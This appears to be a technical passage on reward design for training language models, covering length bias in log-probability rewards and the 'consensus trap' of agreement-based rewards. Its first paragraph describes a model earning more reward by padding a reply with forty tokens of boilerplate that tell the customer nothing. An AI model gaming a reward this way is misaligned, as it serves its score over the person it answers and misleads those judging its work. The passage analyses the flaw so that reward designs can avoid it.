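A cross-prompt reward favours different stock replies depending on how it handles length. Adding up log-probabilities favours short replies, because every extra token lowers the total, while averaging them favours predictable padding. Suppose a ten-token answer averages −0.5 per token, and the model adds forty tokens of familiar boilerplate that average −0.05. The average for the whole reply rises to −0.14, so the model gets a higher reward for a longer answer that gives the customer no more information.

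Taking logarithms also affects which answers the model can learn from. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares rewards based on the probability of a reference answer. If that probability starts near zero, the model learns nothing when the probability itself is the reward, which is a problem for long answers. The logarithm still distinguishes between very small probabilities. The rewards in that study score a given reference answer, whereas CPC-GRPO has only the model's own answers to score.

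A mistake the model makes under every paraphrase will therefore earn a high reward. Pan, Yan and colleagues call this the "consensus trap" in *CoVerRL*, which studies majority-vote rewards. Their method has the same model alternate between generating answers and checking them, so agreement is not the only source of reward. CPC-GRPO could use a similar check, though it would require more computation, and a model that consistently answers that the warranty lasts three years may also approve that answer when checking it.
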